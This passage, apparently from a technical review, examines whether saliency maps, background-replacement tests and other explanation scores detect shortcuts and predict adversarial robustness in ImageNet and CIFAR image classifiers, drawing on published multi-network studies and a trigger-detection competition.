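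The 49% applies to people choosing from a list that includes the right answer, which a developer doesn't have. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) challenged entrants to beat the 49% and to identify, without the list, four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret. One team set a new record on the original test, though the styles remained hard to find. Two of the five entries, including that team's, found all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

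Both of these entries compared the faulty network with a normal one. One ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was. Comparing the networks works well when a fault has been added to a known classifier, but it would miss a shortcut that both networks had learned from the same photographs.

### Replacing the background

The direct way to measure reliance on backgrounds is to change them. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2021), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from other photographs of the same class and some from photographs of a random class. The measure is

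background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

A classifier might be right 85% of the time when objects are pasted onto backgrounds from other images of the same class, such as a cow onto another cow's background, but 77% of the time when the backgrounds are random, a gap of 8 percentage points. Comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs would be less informative, because cutting and pasting can leave odd edges that lower accuracy by themselves. Both kinds of pasted image have such edges, so their effect on the gap largely cancels out.

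The background gap doesn't depend on an attribution method, and anyone who measures it on the same images should get nearly the same result. Training on pasted images can shrink the gap, but mostly by making the classifier less dependent on backgrounds, which is what the gap is meant to measure. Researchers have since compared 326 classifiers on a similar measure called object focus.

The accuracy gap means little without the accuracy itself, because a classifier that guesses at random has no gap. The gap also doesn't show which part of the background the classifier uses, or whether using it is a fault.

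Tests that change the background cannot detect shortcuts on the object itself. Selvaraju and colleagues used saliency maps to find that their doctor-and-nurse classifier relied on faces and hair, which changing the background would not have revealed.

The approaches differ mainly in what the user must know in advance:

| Approach | What it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering saliency maps | Many images that contain the cue, and a person to judge the groups | Unsuspected cues that recur in similar places |
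| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, a balanced reference classifier and aligned images | Regions linked to the attribute, even if people cannot see the cue |
| Feature synthesis | Access to the network and, ideally, a normal one for comparison | Unsuspected objects or patches, even if no available image contains them |
| Replacing backgrounds | Outlines of the objects | The accuracy lost when the background changes |
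| Adding or removing a cue | A specific suspect | The effect of that cue on predictions |

Saliency maps and interventions therefore work best in sequence, with the maps used to find a possible cue and the intervention to test it, as in Lapuschkin and colleagues' study. Missing a shortcut is more serious than a false alarm, because the intervention will show that a false cue has no effect, but nobody will think to test a cue they haven't noticed. A developer can miss even a tag that can sway the network on more than 85% of images, if none of the images they inspect has it.

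## Comparing explanation scores with measured robustness across many classifiers

Researchers can test whether an explanation score measures robustness by calculating it for many classifiers, measuring their robustness separately and checking whether the score predicts it. A correlation between the two is not enough, because accuracy and training method can affect both. Suppose that across fifty classifiers, a score has a correlation of 0.6 with robustness and 0.75 with accuracy, while accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with robustness. Since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the correlation between the score and robustness is what we would expect if accuracy alone linked them, and the partial correlation controlling for accuracy is zero.

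Differences in training method can mislead in the same way. Suppose ten ordinary networks have speckled maps and almost no robust accuracy, while ten adversarially trained networks have clean maps and about 50% robust accuracy. A score of how clean the maps are would correlate strongly with robustness across all twenty networks, even if it could not rank the networks within either group. Anyone who knew which networks were adversarially trained could make the same prediction without the maps.

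### Twelve networks and nine attribution methods

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and adversarial images. The paper measured robust accuracy with a seven-step attack that limited the total length of the change to the image.

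The researchers used nine attribution methods. Three rely on gradients (the input gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP), and two weight the network's last feature maps (CAM and Grad-CAM). The other four (LIME, RISE and two methods that search for the most influential region) mask parts of the image. For each architecture, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions classified correctly. They left out photographs in which the object's bounding box filled more than half the frame, because even a blob at the centre scores well on those.

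The maps were scored with four metrics: the pointing game, insertion, deletion, and a box test, which a map passes if the box derived from it and the annotated box have an IoU above 0.5. With gradient-based methods, adversarially trained networks did significantly better on the two localisation metrics, the pointing game and the box test, but there was no significant difference with the other two groups of methods. On a second set of 2,000 photographs, chosen at random and including some that the networks misclassified, the ordinary networks did better with the masking methods. Someone who used only integrated gradients could therefore conclude that robust networks focus more on the object, while someone who used only masking methods could conclude the opposite.

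Choosing the highest-scoring attribution method does not solve this problem. Grad-CAM and RISE tied for the best average rank across the four metrics. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, which took 34 milliseconds per image, while RISE took about 8.5 seconds. But neither method is among those whose localisation scores separated robust networks from ordinary ones.

A method's settings can also affect the comparison. The default settings of the masking methods were meant for ordinary networks, so Nourelahi and colleagues retuned the settings for each network. For one method, the best number of search steps was 400 or 500 for the ordinary networks and 10 for all five adversarially trained ones. With the defaults, the robust networks would have received worse maps for a reason unrelated to what they had learned.

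Ordinary networks had better insertion scores and adversarially trained networks had better deletion scores, whichever group of methods produced the maps, because adversarially trained networks are less confident. Across networks, the average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average confidence. For a photograph of a pay phone, the CAM maps from the two versions of GoogLeNet looked alike, yet one version had the better deletion score and the other had the better insertion score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either metric to compare networks that differ in confidence.

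Their published averages can be set beside the robust accuracy of each network:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pointing game | Box test | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.6% | 0.2% | 78.0% | 43.8% | 0.074 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 39.8% | 22.3% | 77.5% | 41.8% | 0.030 |
| MobileNet-v2 | Ordinary | 71.9% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 50.3% | 0.086 |
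| MobileNet-v2 | Adversarial | 50.4% | 29.7% | 83.6% | 50.7% | 0.034 |
| GoogLeNet | Ordinary | 69.8% | 0.1% | 84.6% | 50.9% | 0.073 |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 50.9% | 31.2% | 84.3% | 52.6% | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.4% | 80.1% | 46.1% | 0.108 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 36.1% | 84.6% | 53.3% | 0.057 |
| DenseNet-161 | Ordinary | 77.1% | 0.5% | 80.4% | 45.7% | 0.135 |
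| DenseNet-161 | Adversarial | 66.1% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 52.1% | 0.054 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.3% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 73.6% | 78.5% | 48.1% | 0.121 |

The pointing game ranks the five adversarially trained networks in exactly the order of their robust accuracy. Their accuracy on unattacked images gives the same order, so the saliency maps add nothing to a measurement every developer already has. The attack reduces the accuracy of all five ordinarily trained networks to about 0.5% or less, which leaves almost no difference in robustness to predict.

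Across all twelve networks, the rank correlation with robust accuracy is only 0.15 for the pointing game and 0.27 for the box test. The ordinary GoogLeNet has one of the highest pointing game scores, although the attack succeeds on almost every image, and the AdvProp network with the highest robust accuracy has one of the lowest. Deletion also fails to reflect the robustness of the AdvProp networks, which are as confident as ordinary networks and have slightly worse deletion scores than the ordinary ResNet-50.

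These low correlations depend heavily on the two AdvProp networks. Without them, the correlations rise to 0.50 and 0.53, though neither is statistically significant with only ten networks. The AdvProp networks' robust accuracy is also surprisingly high, just 3 to 8 percentage points below their ordinary accuracy, and an attack stronger than this seven-step one might lower it a lot. A moderate relation between localisation and robustness is therefore still possible. But a network with a localisation score of 84% could withstand about a third of attacks or almost none.

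### Likeness to human and primate vision

Larger studies have compared robustness with how closely networks resemble people. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's prediction. The average length of this change is the network's perturbation tolerance.

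Linsley and colleagues also compared where the changes fell with human importance maps from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of objects that matter for recognising them, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. They calculated the rank correlation between each adversarial change and the importance map for the same photograph, and called the average "adversarial alignment". Each step of the attack follows the gradient of the loss, so this measure is closely related to the plausibility of a gradient map, although an adversarial change is not itself a saliency map.

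More accurate networks tolerated larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the changes that fooled them agreed less with the human maps (−0.53). One network with 89.6% accuracy had an alignment with the human maps of −0.15, while another with 79.0% accuracy had 0.38. In general, networks had either high tolerance or high alignment, so a developer who preferred networks with human-like attack patterns would have tended to choose ones that are easier to fool.

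The trade-off may partly reflect architecture. Vision transformers were more tolerant on average and convolutional networks were more aligned, so combining the two groups would produce a negative relation even if neither group had one on its own.

Networks trained with some methods do not fit this pattern. Adversarially trained networks were tolerant and moderately aligned, but inaccurate. Linsley and colleagues also trained 14 networks with the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the training objective that pulls the network's gradients towards the human maps. Attacks on these networks matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any others. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but it was 14% more accurate. Human-like attack patterns can therefore go with more or less robustness, depending on which training methods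 are in the sample.

The tolerances are probably too high, because each attack took only three steps and may have missed smaller changes. Some networks also take larger images as input, which increases the length of a change even if each pixel changes by the same amount. Image size is unlikely to explain the relation with accuracy, which was about as strong (0.72) with attacks that limited the change to each colour value.

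Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used a stronger attack and a broader set of comparisons. They took 118 networks from Brain-Score, a library of tests for how closely a network resembles biological vision, and scored them on its 106 benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising objects in distorted images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, allowing each colour value to change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. They kept these limits low because higher ones would reduce most networks' accuracy to zero and leave no differences to explain.

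For each group of benchmarks, they checked how much of the variation in robust accuracy the average score explained:

| Benchmarks | Most variance explained | Equivalent correlation | Limits with a significant relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | 0.36 | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.27 | Only the lowest |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.52 | The two lowest |

The engineering benchmarks predict robust accuracy best, although they have the least to do with biological vision, since several of them test whether a network can handle altered images. Many behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robust accuracy at the two higher limits.

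A few individual benchmarks correlated more strongly with robustness than the averages did. They include two that compare networks with the brain's responses to textures, and several that use images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks that more often answered "cat" tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, one for each of 106 benchmarks at each of three limits, so the highest ones may be partly due to chance. The correlations are also not adjusted for accuracy or training method.

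Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first layers imitate the visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not work on them. They suspect that the design interferes with the gradients that attacks rely on. If so, these networks may be less robust than previously reported.

These benchmarks measure likeness to biological vision, not the faithfulness or plausibility of an explanation, and none of them scores a saliency map. A network could closely resemble the visual cortex and still have misleading Grad-CAM maps. The results do weaken one argument for using plausible maps as a sign of robustness, because it assumes that a network with more human-like vision is harder to fool.

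### Object focus and other qualities in 326 networks

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration (how well a classifier's confidence matches its chance of being right) and three kinds of robustness. It leaves out explainability because any score for it depends on a particular explanation method, and different networks might need different methods. Instead, it includes object focus, which can be measured without a saliency map. Object focus is one minus the background gap, so a higher value means the classifier relies less on backgrounds.

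Object focus had a strong rank correlation with every other quality except calibration. No saliency score did as well, but the correlations do not control for accuracy, which was also related to most of the other qualities. Hesse and colleagues divide each robustness measurement by ordinary accuracy, so a network that is right on 80% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones scores 0.5. This only partly corrects for accuracy, because developers who make a network more accurate, for example with more training data, often improve its other qualities too.

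Their comparisons of matched groups of networks show more clearly what happens when only one part of the design changes. In each cell, the first figure is the average for standard networks and the second is the average for the alternative:

| Alternative | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-distribution robustness | Object focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
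| Vision-language training | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Self-supervised, only the last layer trained on labels | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Self-supervised, whole network then trained on labels | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| B-cos layers | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.56 → 0.46 | 0.93 → 0.90 |

Adversarial training made networks about four times as robust to attacks but did not significantly change their object focus. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, were almost as accurate on sketches and other unusual images as on ordinary photographs, but they had the same object focus as standard networks. Object focus remains a good measure of reliance on backgrounds, but it did not reflect either of these large gains in robustness.

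No single score could track every kind of robustness in this collection, because adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with corruption or out-of-distribution robustness across all 326 networks. The correlations were negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers.

Adversarial training also raised shape bias, the share of conflicting-cue images that a network classifies by shape instead of texture, from 0.29 to 0.72. This may explain why some benchmarks did well in Hoak and colleagues' study. If their sample included some adversarially trained networks, a shape benchmark could predict robustness merely by separating those networks from the rest.

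Attention maps show how much weight a transformer gives to each patch of an image. Earlier work found that in self-supervised transformers, which first learn from images without labels, these maps closely follow the outlines of objects. Yet self-supervised networks had an average object focus of 0.88 when only their last layer was trained on labels (linear probing), compared with 0.93 for networks trained on labels from the start. Hesse and colleagues conclude that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

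This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The comparison covers 13 pairs of networks, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers did not compare attention maps with object focus network by network. Moreover, attention maps describe only the backbone, while object focus also depends on the last layer. A backbone could attend mostly to the cow and still pass on enough information about the grass for the last layer to use. When developers then trained the whole network on labels, object focus rose to 0.95. In either case, the attention map is misleading for someone judging the finished classifier, because it does not show how the last layer uses the backbone's output.

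B-cos networks are a second reason not to assume that a design that makes explanations clearer also makes predictions harder to change. To be more interpretable, they replace the usual linear steps with ones that encourage the weights to align with the input. Their adversarial robustness averaged 0.02, compared with 0.07 for matching standard networks, and their object focus was also lower. The difference in accuracy (75% against 77%) is too small to explain the gap. Both groups are easy to fool, though, and better explanations may be worth the lower robustness for some users.

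### Scores for single predictions

A score may also help to decide whether to trust a single prediction. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed a score that measures how often the predicted label stays the same when pixels chosen by saliency are replaced. Changing pixels at random would be inefficient, because an image can be altered in a huge number of ways and most of its pixels hardly affect the output.

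The procedure starts with a saliency map, made for example with integrated gradients and a black baseline. If pixel j has the value xⱼ and the attribution Aⱼ, the program selects it with probability

P(j) = |Aⱼ / xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ / xₖ|

It then sets the selected pixels to black. After making many altered copies in this way, it calculates

confidence = copies that keep the predicted label / all copies

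Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along the path by the pixel's value, and dividing the attribution by that value removes this factor. For instance, a bright pixel with a value of 0.8 and an attribution of 0.4 has a ratio of 0.5, while a dark pixel with a value of 0.1 and an attribution of 0.1 has a ratio of 1. The dark pixel is twice as likely to be selected because the output is more sensitive to it.

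Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. The network still classified it as a yawl after they masked the most important 4% of the attributions. When they added an adversarial patch that changed the label to "banana", masking the most important pixels often restored the label "yawl". The project's poster, *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on photographs with such patches. The score was also low for other attacked images and for images unlike the training data, where accuracy was low too.

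This is a sensible use of a saliency map, because the final score depends on the classifier's behaviour, not on how the map looks. However, it does not show how much the map contributes. Researchers could measure this by masking the same number of pixels using a random map or an edge detector and comparing the results. They could also check whether the score identifies errors better than the network's own softmax probability, which takes no extra computation.

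Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made the second comparison for a similar score that uses no saliency map. They applied six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, noise, blur, compression, and slight increases in brightness and contrast. Their consistency score is

½ · (share of changes that keep the label) + ½ · (1 − average change in the top probability)

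They used AUC to measure how well this consistency score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On clean images, the AUC averaged over 16 combinations of network and dataset was 0.82 for consistency and 0.88 for the softmax probability of the predicted class. Consistency had the lower AUC in all 16 combinations and took roughly 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

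The explanation lies in the margin, the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. Kalita and Singh prove that a change to the image can alter the label only if

margin ≤ √2 · d

where d is the length of the resulting change in the logits. For example, if the top two logits are 5 and 3, the margin is 2. The smallest change that closes it lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1, which has a length of √2. The clean output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if wrong predictions move farther than correct ones with the same margin. On clean images they hardly did. Among images with similar margins, the distance moved separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUC of just 0.515.

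Consistency did help when something had distorted the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise, its AUC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. For distinguishing clean images from ones attacked with a limit of 2 per colour value, its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. The attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class, so confidence is worse than guessing at this task.

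Both exceptions have limits. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence and fitted the combination on other types of damage, the gain on noisy images almost vanished. Against attacks, a measure of how far the network's internal features moved did better than consistency (0.91). An attacker who also aimed for stable predictions could evade the check, but only 6% of those attacks changed the label at a limit of 4.

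The same researchers tested whether average consistency predicts robustness across 13 networks. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on damaged images almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99), and once they controlled for clean accuracy, consistency added almost nothing (partial correlation 0.08). Consistency correlated at 0.79 with the part of robustness that clean accuracy didn't explain, but this came almost entirely from one badly trained network. When they removed that network and refitted the accuracy relation on a different scale, the correlation fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

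An explanation-based score could fail in the same way, so its developers should report what it adds to simpler baselines. These are accuracy and training method when comparing classifiers, and softmax confidence or the margin when judging single predictions. They need almost no extra computation and do not depend on an attribution method. Many saliency maps are also computed from the same logits as the confidence, so a score based on them may repeat information already in the output. The comparison needs to include noisy and attacked images as well as clean ones, because confidence fails on noisy and attacked images and another score is most likely to be useful there.
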